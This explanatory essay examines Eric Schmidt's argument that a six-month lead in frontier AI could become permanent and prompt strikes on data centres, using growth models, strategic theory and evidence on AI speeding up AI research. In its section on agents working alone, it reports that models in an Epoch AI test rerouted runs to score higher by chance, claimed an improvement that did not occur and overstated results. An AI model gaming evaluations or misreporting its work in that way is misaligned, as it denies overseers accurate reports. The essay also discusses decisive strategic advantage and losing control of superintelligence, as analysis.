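# The claim that a six-month lead in frontier AI could become permanent and provoke strikes on data centres

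## What the argument says and where it comes from

Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, has argued since 2025 that a country only six months behind in artificial intelligence (AI) might never catch up, and that its government, foreseeing this, might bomb the leading country's data centres. The claim combines two older ideas. Computer scientists have long speculated that machines able to do AI research would speed up their own improvement, and scholars of war have long held that a state may attack because it expects to be weaker later. The claim concerns the United States, which leads, and China, which follows. Their companies build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

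Frontier AI needs a great deal of compute, the hardware and processing power that companies use to train and run their systems. Most of it is in large data centres. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, in March 2026, Schmidt said the standard new American data centre draws about 400 megawatts and measures roughly half a mile by 500 feet (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). A rival that wanted to stop an AI project by force could therefore target these buildings.

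The argument also relies on two kinds of AI that its proponents expect. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Proponents usually expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster.

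### The scenario

Schmidt made the best-known version of the argument in a conversation with the technologist Bilawal Sidhu at the TED conference. TED's *Artificial intelligence* playlist includes the talk, and *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025), a repost of the video's description, dates the recording to 11 April 2025. In Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt describes a two-player game in which Sidhu is "the good guy" and Schmidt is "the bad guy". Both are on the same path to superintelligence, and Sidhu is six months ahead.

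Schmidt argues that being six months behind, which sounds "pretty good", could mean never catching up. He describes a leading company that has a thousand programmers and is creating a million AI ones, which need electricity but not food and do not quit. With that workforce, progress speeds up, and it speeds up again as superintelligence gets closer. If the leader reaches superintelligence first, Schmidt says, speaking as the competitor, "I will not be able to catch you", and the leader will have the tools to reinvent the world "and in particular, destroy me".

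The trailing player would first try to steal the leader's code, then send in spies. If that failed, he would tamper with the leader's model, damaging it enough to put himself a day ahead. Schmidt stipulates that Sidhu's security defeats every attempt, which leaves one choice: "Bomb your data center." Schmidt added that such conversations are already going on "around nuclear opponents", and that "legitimate people", whom he did not name, regard pre-emption as the only solution. He estimated that all this would come in "probably five years".

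Bombing is the last option on this list, and the follower considers it only because the leader's defences are perfect. If the follower's hackers or spies still had some success, it would have less reason to bomb. In this scenario, better security at the leader's AI companies would therefore remove the follower's gentler options first, which is awkward for the leader.

What Schmidt calls "preemption" is also more accurately called a preventive attack, because the follower attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, and in this scenario nobody is about to attack the follower. The distinction matters for judging how likely the attack is, since a preventive attacker gives up a peace it still has to avoid a danger that may never arrive.

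Schmidt also did not explain how the leader would "destroy" a nuclear-armed country. The United States and China both build their nuclear forces to have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. It is not obvious that better software would remove that ability.

Two months later Schmidt repeated the story at the AI+ Expo in Washington, an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the non-profit that he chairs and largely funds. Goldman (2025) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* that Schmidt now named the United States as the leader, with its competitor about six months behind. He said that so small a gap could mean a fairly stable balance of power in other international contests, but that in AI, past a certain level of capability, progress becomes so steep that the trailing side never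 catches up. That side would then have to consider bombing its opponent's data centres to prevent permanent dominance.

In both versions the leader becomes dominant and the follower strikes, so the data centres at risk are American. Some people in Washington are discussing the opposite attack. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a report by a former national security adviser who wants the United States to consider striking Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. That proposal rests on different reasoning, which partly conflicts with the idea of a permanent lead, because a leader who was sure that the follower could never catch up would have little reason to bomb it for getting close.

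Goldman's article wrongly traces the scenario, together with a doctrine for managing it, to *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher. The doctrine is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It dates from March 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote "We introduce the concept" in the abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Fortune (2025) correctly called it a "new paper" on 6 March, about five weeks before the TED conversation and three months before the magazine ran Goldman's piece.

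### The five links

The argument comes apart into five claims, each of which needs the ones before it.

1. **Progress feeds on itself.** AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems, so the leader's rate of improvement rises as its systems improve.
2. **The follower cannot catch up.** It may travel the same curve only six months later, but the curve is by then so steep that the difference between the two sides' systems keeps growing, and copying, spying and spending do not close it.
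3. **The lead becomes lasting power.** The leader turns better AI into enough military and economic strength to get its way even against a nuclear-armed rival, and it keeps that position.
4. **The follower foresees this.** Its government comes to believe the first three claims while there is still time to act, and it can tell roughly how close the leader is.
5. **An attack looks better than waiting.** The follower's government judges that a strike would stop or delay the leader for long enough to be worth the retaliation, and that no bargain or milder measure would serve.

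Schmidt gave a general reason for links 1 and 2 at TED, saying that AI companies are "network-effect businesses", in which the slope of improvement "determines everything". In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he called AI "a learning machine" and said that everything accelerates when the machine learns faster. Economists use "network effect" more narrowly, for a product that becomes more useful as more people use it, as telephones did. The example of the thousand programmers and their million AI colleagues illustrates a different mechanism, in which research produces AI that then does more research. That mechanism may well be real, but the success of search engines and social networks is not evidence for it.

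Schmidt gave no comparable reason for the other three links. Link 3 rests on his remark about tools to reinvent the world and a list of what the leader would control ("economic dominance, innovation, surveillance"). For link 4, the trailing player just says he is sure that the leader will get there. For link 5, Schmidt rules out the alternatives to bombing but doesn't say what the bombed country would do next. Later in the talk he recalled Kissinger's view that war with China would most likely come by accident, and the summer of 1914, when a small event escalated into a general war. That is a different route to war, because an accidental war doesn't require any government to conclude that attack is its best option.

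A chain of this kind is weaker than it sounds when told as a story. If each of the five links had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a one in six chance (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out that the last two links depend on what a government believes. If Beijing were convinced that an American lead was about to become permanent, it might attack even if the first three links were false. All three could also be true without an attack following, because the follower noticed too late or preferred subordination to a war with a nuclear power. So either claim, that a lead could become permanent or that it would provoke strikes, could be wrong without the other being wrong.

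Hendrycks and colleagues add a motive that the five links leave out. A state racing for superintelligence might lose control of its own system, which would endanger everyone, including its rivals. A trailing state that feared this could want to sabotage the leader's project without believing that the leader would ever dominate it. Unlike the TED story, the paper also cites the prospect of attack to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, had proposed. The paper argues that satellites could easily spot such a facility and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

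### Where the ideas come from

The first link is much older than Schmidt's interest in it. Hendrycks and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that a thinking machine would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was writing about machines and people, and did not discuss rival states or what would happen to a second laboratory half a year behind.

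In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added competition between projects to the argument. He asked whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. A state with that advantage could get its way against all others and keep that position indefinitely. Bostrom's answer depends on how long the jump from roughly human ability to superintelligence takes, compared with how far apart the leading projects are. If the jump takes days or weeks, the front-runner will probably finish before anyone else has begun, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. The importance of a six-month lead therefore depends on the speed of the jump. Schmidt's scenario assumes a jump fast enough to make six months decisive, but at TED he gave no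 figure for how long it would take.

Hendrycks and colleagues have since put rough numbers on the mechanism. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which would equal the labour of a million researchers, the same figure as in Schmidt's story. Yet they go on to consider only a tenfold speed-up, enough to fit a decade of AI development into a year. Progress need not speed up in proportion to the size of the workforce, and how much faster the extra labour would make it is one of the main things link 1 depends on. Their strategic conclusion does not require an explosion, however. They argue that a milder acceleration could also outpace rivals, and that a first mover's advantage might last "for years—or indefinitely".

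By 2025 enough people held such views for researchers to treat them as a school of thought. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, automated research gives the leader an insurmountable lead in AI, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, and the leader uses that advantage to neutralise its opponents. These steps correspond closely to links 1 to 3. The paper's examples include a pitch to investors in which the AI company Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The paper also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents.

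The doctrine assumes, as Amadori and colleagues point out, that the leader can keep its superintelligence under control. Its adherents seldom give this premise prominence. Without that control, no state gains lasting power from winning, and link 3 fails for a reason unrelated to the follower. At TED, Schmidt listed recursive self-improvement "which you can't control" among the points at which the industry would want to unplug a system. His leader reaches superintelligence through that same process, which might therefore be grounds for switching the system off. Schmidt also told Sidhu, in reply to calls for a halt, that stopping things in a globally competitive market "doesn't really work", so he may expect competition to prevent a shutdown.

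### What Schmidt has said since

At the Abundance Summit in March 2026, Schmidt told the first half of the story again, without the bombing. This time a company with a thousand AI researchers switches on an AI research agent and soon has perhaps a million agents, as many as its electricity allows. He attributed this scenario to what he calls the San Francisco consensus, "because everyone in San Francisco believes this", and said people there expect the superintelligence moment in two to three years. In The Singju Post's transcript, he does not adopt that forecast himself. He said recursive self-improvement is "not happening yet". He had spent the previous week reviewing research on it and found that scientists disagreed about the right approach. He thought the laboratory tests so far were "kind of demos" and that it was too early to know.

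He also said on that occasion that the curve must flatten somewhere, although nobody had yet found the limit. This matters for link 2 because, if AI progress levels off, a follower can reach the plateau after the leader does. The lead is then permanent only if the leader has used the interval to make it so.

Schmidt has been inconsistent about whether self-improvement has begun. City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control* quotes him saying, at an event of his Special Competitive Studies Project, that "computers are now doing self-improvement", which is hard to reconcile with "not happening yet". By 29 November 2026 he apparently believed again that it had begun. Mark (2026), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, reproduces a post on X in which Schmidt says of recursive self-improvement that "it's occurring now, this month" and that he cannot keep up with the gains.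 The post gives neither the occasion nor the surrounding conversation, so it is weaker evidence of his view than the March transcript. The inconsistency may be partly a matter of definition. In March he reserved the term for a system that could obey the instruction to start, learn everything and report what it had discovered, but computers could do much less than that and still count as improving themselves.

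Schmidt's five-year estimate was for the arrival of the standoff, so it points to about 2030. As reported, none of his 2026 statements gives a new date of his own for it. His forecasts for AGI are separate. Al-Sibai reports that Schmidt, speaking at a summit his think tank co-hosted, expected AGI within "three to five years". In October 2026 he gave an interview to Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), mentions AGI in five to ten years but credits the forecast to experts.

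At TED, the six-month lead was an assumption in a game. In the Norges Bank interview, according to InternetUA, Schmidt instead used six months as an estimate of how far China actually trails the United States, with Chinese developers using distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He gave the same figure in San Francisco on 22 October 2026. According to China Daily's Chinese-language report, *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), he said that China's lag had been one to two years and had shrunk to about six months within the past year or two.

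If that is right, the follower gained ground while AI was advancing very fast, which counts against the claim that a follower cannot catch up. Schmidt's defenders could answer that link 2 applies only once AI is doing most of the research, and that the follower gained ground before then. They could add that a lag in months is not the same as a difference in ability. Both replies are fair, but the first means that past catch-up can neither support nor refute the claim.

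Schmidt has also softened his tone towards the follower. At TED he played that role as "Mr. Evil". In March 2026 he said China was a competitor and "not enemy", though he also wanted the United States to do "whatever it takes" to win the AI race. China Daily reports that in October he said the competition was not zero-sum and called for dialogue and cooperation.

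## How a constant six-month lag can mean a growing gap in capability

Schmidt's six months is a lag, the time the follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. He worries about the capability gap, the difference between what the two sides' systems can do on the same date. The gap can grow while the lag stays the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, illustrated this with two identical cars in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), a 2021 post correcting his own earlier argument. If one car enters a motorway ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

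A six-month lag can become permanent only if something happens that does not happen to the two cars. A few simple growth models help to show what. Their numbers are illustrative, and because "capability" has no agreed unit, how large the gap looks depends on the measure used.

### Steady exponential growth

Suppose that capability doubles at regular intervals, and that the follower stays six months behind the leader on the same curve. The leader's advantage is then six months of growth. If capability doubles every year, the leader is half a doubling ahead, and its level is 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times the follower's. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is two doublings ahead, and its level is 4 times the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, and its level is 64 times the follower's.

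If capability doubles every year and the follower stays six months behind, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's doesn't change. A leader that starts at 1 reaches 2 after one year, when the follower is at 1.41, and 32 after five years, when the follower is at 22.6. The absolute difference has grown from 0.59 to 9.4, but the leader is still 41% ahead. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, makes the same point about whole economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will always be eight times the size.

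Schmidt's scenario, in which the leader pulls further and further ahead, therefore requires the growth rate to rise, not just to be high. If the doubling time fell from a year to three months and then to one month, the leader's advantage would grow from 1.41 times to 4 times and eventually to 64 times, even if the follower stayed six months behind.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used a similar conversion in an argument about power. He started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that, on several occasions since that revolution began, a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to take over the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole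 world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be enough. At that speed, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years of Industrial Revolution progress. Kokotajlo's post gives 15 to 150 years, which would require progress to be three times faster still. The argument also assumes that a lead measured in months does not shrink as progress speeds up, an assumption he later withdrew.

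### When better AI speeds up research

A standard way to model self-improving AI is the equation

dA/dt = kA^(1+e)

Here A is the level of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the overall pace, and e measures how strongly better AI speeds up research. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^e.

If e is below zero, proportional growth slows as AI improves. Better AI still helps with research, but not enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems. With e = −0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and the proportional advantage from a fixed six-month lead shrinks towards zero. If e is zero, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If e is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, about 71% as long with e = 0.5 and half as long with e = 1.

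Even at e = 0, better AI produces more progress per month. Similarly, the interest in a savings account earns interest, but the balance still grows by the same percentage every year. So "AI improves AI" does not by itself imply that progress accelerates, and Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* sets out to explain when a positive feedback loop does make it accelerate.

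Splitting research into its inputs shows where e comes from. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson sketches a formula for the growth rate of technology, (K^a × C^b)^λ × A^(−β). A is the level of technology, K is physical capital, C is cognitive labour, and a and b are the shares of capital and labour, which add up to 1. λ allows for the possibility that doubling research effort does not double the pace of progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Davidson had robots and factories in mind, but the formula can also describe AI software if K is the compute for experiments. Once AI does the research, C rises in proportion to A. If K stays fixed, e then equals bλ − β.

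With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, e is 0.5 if research needs only labour (b = 1), and progress accelerates. If compute for experiments matters as much as labour (b = 0.5), e is zero and the explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth. A million AI programmers would then speed up progress far less than expected from their number, because they would have to share the same chips. Nobody knows the value of e. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that existing estimates of the feedback's strength rest on weak data and misspecified models.

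### A worked case

Suppose e = 1, the leader starts at A = 1, and k is set so that the first doubling takes 12 months. The next doubling takes 6 months, the one after that 3, then 1.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 24 months, so A goes to infinity at month 24. The formula is A = 1/(1 − t/24), with t in months. The follower is on the same curve, six months behind.

| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Ratio | Month in which the follower reaches the leader's level |
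|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| 23 | 24 | 3.43 | 7 | 29 |

The leader's advantage looks manageable for the first year and a half, then grows from twofold to sevenfold in five months. The ratio between their rates of improvement grows even faster, reaching 49 at month 23, when the leader's level is rising by 24 a month and the follower's by about 0.5. Schmidt's remark that the slope of improvement determines everything fits this part of the curve well. But the follower has not slowed down, and at month 29 it will be improving as fast as the leader was at month 23.

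The ratio in this example is 1 + 6/(24 − t), so it depends on how the six-month lag compares with the time left before the curve goes vertical. The leader is twice as capable as the follower with six months left, seven times as capable with one month left, and about 27 times as capable with a week left. This illustrates numerically Bostrom's point that how much a lead matters depends on how long the jump to superintelligence takes.

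Davidson uses the same equation for national output. A larger economy starts further along the curve, so in this model one that is eight times as large as another reaches the vertical part in an eighth of the time and ends up producing more than 99% of world output. Davidson regards this as a simplified starting point and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

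### What happens at a ceiling

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before month 24. Limits on energy, hardware or what software can do would slow the growth, and Schmidt conceded in March 2026 that the curve must flatten somewhere.

Suppose progress stops at a level of 24. The leader reaches that level at month 23, when it is seven times as capable as the follower, and stays there. The follower reaches 4 at month 24, 8 at month 27, 12 at month 28 and 24 at month 29, so the ratio falls from 7 to 6, then to 3, 2 and finally 1. The leader is at least four times as capable for only four months, from month 22 to month 26. Raising the ceiling to 240 increases the peak ratio to 61 but lengthens this period only to between seven and eight months. However high the ceiling, the period cannot exceed eight months in this example, because it starts at month 22 and the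 follower reaches any ceiling before month 30.

A sudden stop is unrealistic, but a gradual levelling-off would also let the follower close the gap, though more slowly. The follower would catch up fully only if both sides faced the same ceiling. A limit on what software can do is probably the same for everyone, but a limit set by compute would keep the side with fewer chips at a lower level for as long as it had fewer.

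### How large the gap is depends on the unit

The ratios above are less informative than they look because they depend on how one measures capability. Suppose A is the average number of tasks a system attempts for each one it fails. In the worked case, the leader then fails 50% of tasks at month 12, 25% at month 18 and 4% at month 23, while the follower fails 75%, 50% and 29%. The difference is 25 percentage points each time. The lag is six months by either measure, but success rates show steady progress and a constant gap, while tasks per failure show explosive growth and a widening gap.

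The right measure depends on what the systems are used for. If a job requires 20 such tasks to all succeed, and failures are independent, the leader's system at month 23 completes it 43% of the time and the follower's about 0.1% of the time. If the job allows retries, the same two systems might be almost equally useful.

In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson estimates that in a software explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, six months would correspond to about a millionfold increase in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. At a steady pace, effective compute would have to double about every nine days. He suggests that the increase might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much smarter. That would be a very large advantage, but it is hard to say whether it would make the leader a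 million times more capable. Kokotajlo calls the *AI 2027* timetable his "extremely unconfident best guess".

### Three meanings of "never catch up"

Schmidt's statement that the follower will never catch up could mean that the capability gap widens, that the time lag lengthens, or that the leader stops the follower. He doesn't distinguish between them, and each needs different evidence.

The worked case shows only that the gap in capability widens while the lag stays fixed. The follower still reaches every level six months after the leader, and it draws level if progress stops at a common ceiling. It "never" catches up only in the sense that it is behind on every date until the curve flattens. A government that saw its position this way would have some reason to wait. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) allow that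 a small initial lead may compound into a much larger one, but add that rivals might still expect an American advantage to be temporary because they would eventually catch up.

The lag itself lengthens only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did at the same level. This might happen because the follower has less compute. Kokotajlo suggests that the leader could also extend its lead by attracting the best researchers and most of the investment, or by lobbying for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter.

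How much a persistent handicap lengthens the lag depends on the growth curve. Suppose the follower starts six months behind and works at 80% of the leader's pace. If growth is exponential and the leader doubles every 12 months, the follower doubles every 15, so each doubling adds three months to the lag. After ten doublings the follower is three years behind, and the lag keeps growing without limit. In the explosive case with e = 1, the same handicap stretches the lag from six months to at most twelve, because the follower's curve also goes vertical, at month 36 instead of the month 30 it would reach without the handicap. Explosive growth therefore widens the capability gap dramatically but limits the lag, provided that the follower can keep improving.

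Shared ideas can shorten the follower's lag as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo had overlooked this in 2019, when he assumed that a growing stock of secret ideas meant a growing lead. In his simple model, projects discover ideas, keep some secret and publish others, and progress faster the more ideas they have. If the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 a year, the lag is one year. If general progress speeds up so that the follower gains 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas amount to a lag of only about five weeks. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, its lead grows slightly in ideas but shrinks dramatically in months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

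This correction weakens the case for a lasting lead only if most progress remains public. Kokotajlo still thought that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He later argued to Davidson that leaks and reverse engineering proceed at human speed, so if the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than normal, a product that takes engineers elsewhere months to copy will be obsolete by the time they finish. Davidson replied that those engineers would have powerful AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing. They disagreed largely about how good the follower's AI would be at that point, which depends on the size of the gap they were trying to explain.

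A leader with only a six-month lead could use that time to stop the follower from ever catching up. Kokotajlo agrees that other countries would catch up eventually if nobody interfered, but he expects the leader to interfere. It would know that it had perhaps six months before it had to share power, and it would have superintelligent help in finding a weapon or a political manoeuvre to prevent that. Davidson, who is more sceptical overall, said Kokotajlo's strongest argument was probably that the leader could hold rivals back for years, for instance by sabotage.

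Besides sabotage, the leader could try to build such a large industrial advantage that catching up in software would no longer help the follower much. If robots and factories double once a year, which is roughly what Davidson expects soon after AGI, the leader's stock grows by 41% in six months. If they double every month, it grows 64-fold. Kokotajlo expects the industrial expansion to overlap with the software one and to be much faster than Davidson does, so he thinks a six-month lead could be enough to gain such an advantage.

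Davidson also thinks the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, and if the other countries traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and grow faster. He thinks AI could plausibly raise the American share above half, but the government would also have to stop its own companies from selling technology that foreigners could copy. Unless it did, he expects the companies would compete for those sales, and much of the new machinery would end up in other countries.

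The word "never" could be literally true only if the lag lengthened or the follower were obstructed, and the growth curve causes neither. The lag would lengthen only if the follower had a lasting handicap that outweighed what it learned from others. Obstruction would require a leader able and willing to act within a short period. Schmidt's trailing player seems to move from a widening gap to obstruction within two sentences, saying first that he cannot catch the leader and then that the leader has the tools to destroy him.

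### Are AI companies "network-effect businesses"?

Schmidt attributes a permanent lead to network effects, and the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Eric Schmidt on the Life-Changing Magic of Systematizing, Scaling, and Saying "Thanks"* (2018) reports that he credits much of his success to an interest in network economies and platforms. But a network effect would affect the follower differently from research that speeds itself up.

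The leader often gains users at the follower's expense, which can slow the follower's progress. Suppose two companies improve at rates proportional to their shares of users, and the leader has 60% of users and the follower 40%. If the leader improves by 6% a month, the follower improves by 4%. The leader then doubles its capability about every 12 months and the follower about every 18, so the lag grows by nearly six months with each doubling. This happens even though neither company's growth rate is rising, and the lag grows faster if better products attract more users.

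In the feedback equation, by contrast, the follower's progress depends only on its own level of AI. The million AI programmers improving the leader's software don't make the follower's programmers any less productive.

Schmidt mostly seems to mean research that speeds itself up. In a Bloomberg interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI development*, he described the industry's belief in coming "AI scientists" and said that whoever gets there first "gets a slope like this". He did not mention users. Kokotajlo lists a network effect, in which more users provide more data, as a possible additional "snowball" for the leader, so the two mechanisms could operate together. The network effect would tend to lengthen the lag, but its strength depends on how much the data improves the AI, and customers can switch to another model more easily than they can leave a telephone network that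 all their friends use.

If AI really had strong network effects, as Schmidt's phrase implies when taken literally, a follower could fall further behind in time as well as in capability. That is a stronger conclusion than his example of a million AI programmers supports.

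## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

In the growth equation, progress accelerates by itself only if e, the strength with which better AI speeds up research, is above zero. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at at least one leading company. That doesn't settle whether e is above zero, because leading companies are also adding chips and staff, and progress can speed up for a while even if better AI doesn't fully make up for the growing difficulty of the problems.

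### What has to be automated

AI researchers work in a cycle. They think of a better method, write the code, run experiments, and use the results to decide what to try next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to list everything this work involves at a leading company. The list has six categories and more than sixty tasks, and Epoch AI scores each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

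AI is better at some parts of AI research than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. The paper also cites Anthropic's comparison of its Claude models with human researchers at making research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

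Experiments are harder to multiply than AI researchers. A company can copy an AI researcher for free, but each copy needs chips to run on, and so does every experiment it proposes. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. AI researchers now compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Worldwide AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is very fast by industrial standards but much slower than the jump from a thousand programmers to a million in Schmidt's story.

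### Agents working alone

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents could go through the whole research cycle without help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent the central question of each. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They completed all of the engineering but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model, running in different supporting software, failed in the same way.

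The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not recall the answers. But two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at such work, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's approach to their own question.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that used a more exact comparison. Epoch asked two models to invent a new technique for the later stages of training an AI. It compared the gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

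OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported an improvement that its technique had not produced. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. A company using such agents would need people to check everything, which would offset some of the time saved.

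The SDPO paper was probably in newer models' training data, so Epoch could no longer test whether they would invent the method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but it fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several negative results. Carrying out an idea is therefore part of the difficulty, as well as coming up with one.

The comparison sets a high bar for the models, though, because Epoch chose SDPO for having worked, and most human ideas don't. A human researcher with the same 3,000 hours would probably not have invented anything as good either. Owen and Bye also say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

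Both experiments measured whether AI can replace researchers. AI can speed up research long before it can replace them, if people choose the questions and agents do the engineering. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from inside an AI company.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI, worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

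The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, shows that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the analysis.

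The faster pace makes a six-month lead larger. A company six months behind Anthropic would now be more than fourteen points behind on the index, compared with seven or eight at the old pace.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, though other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check either judgement. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a sensible concern for a company protecting a lead. METR also disclosed that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

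The public evidence is weaker. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic may also really be accelerating more than its rivals, which would best support Schmidt's argument, but the index alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

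Anthropic's public account was more cautious. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as substantial but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists the company's thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

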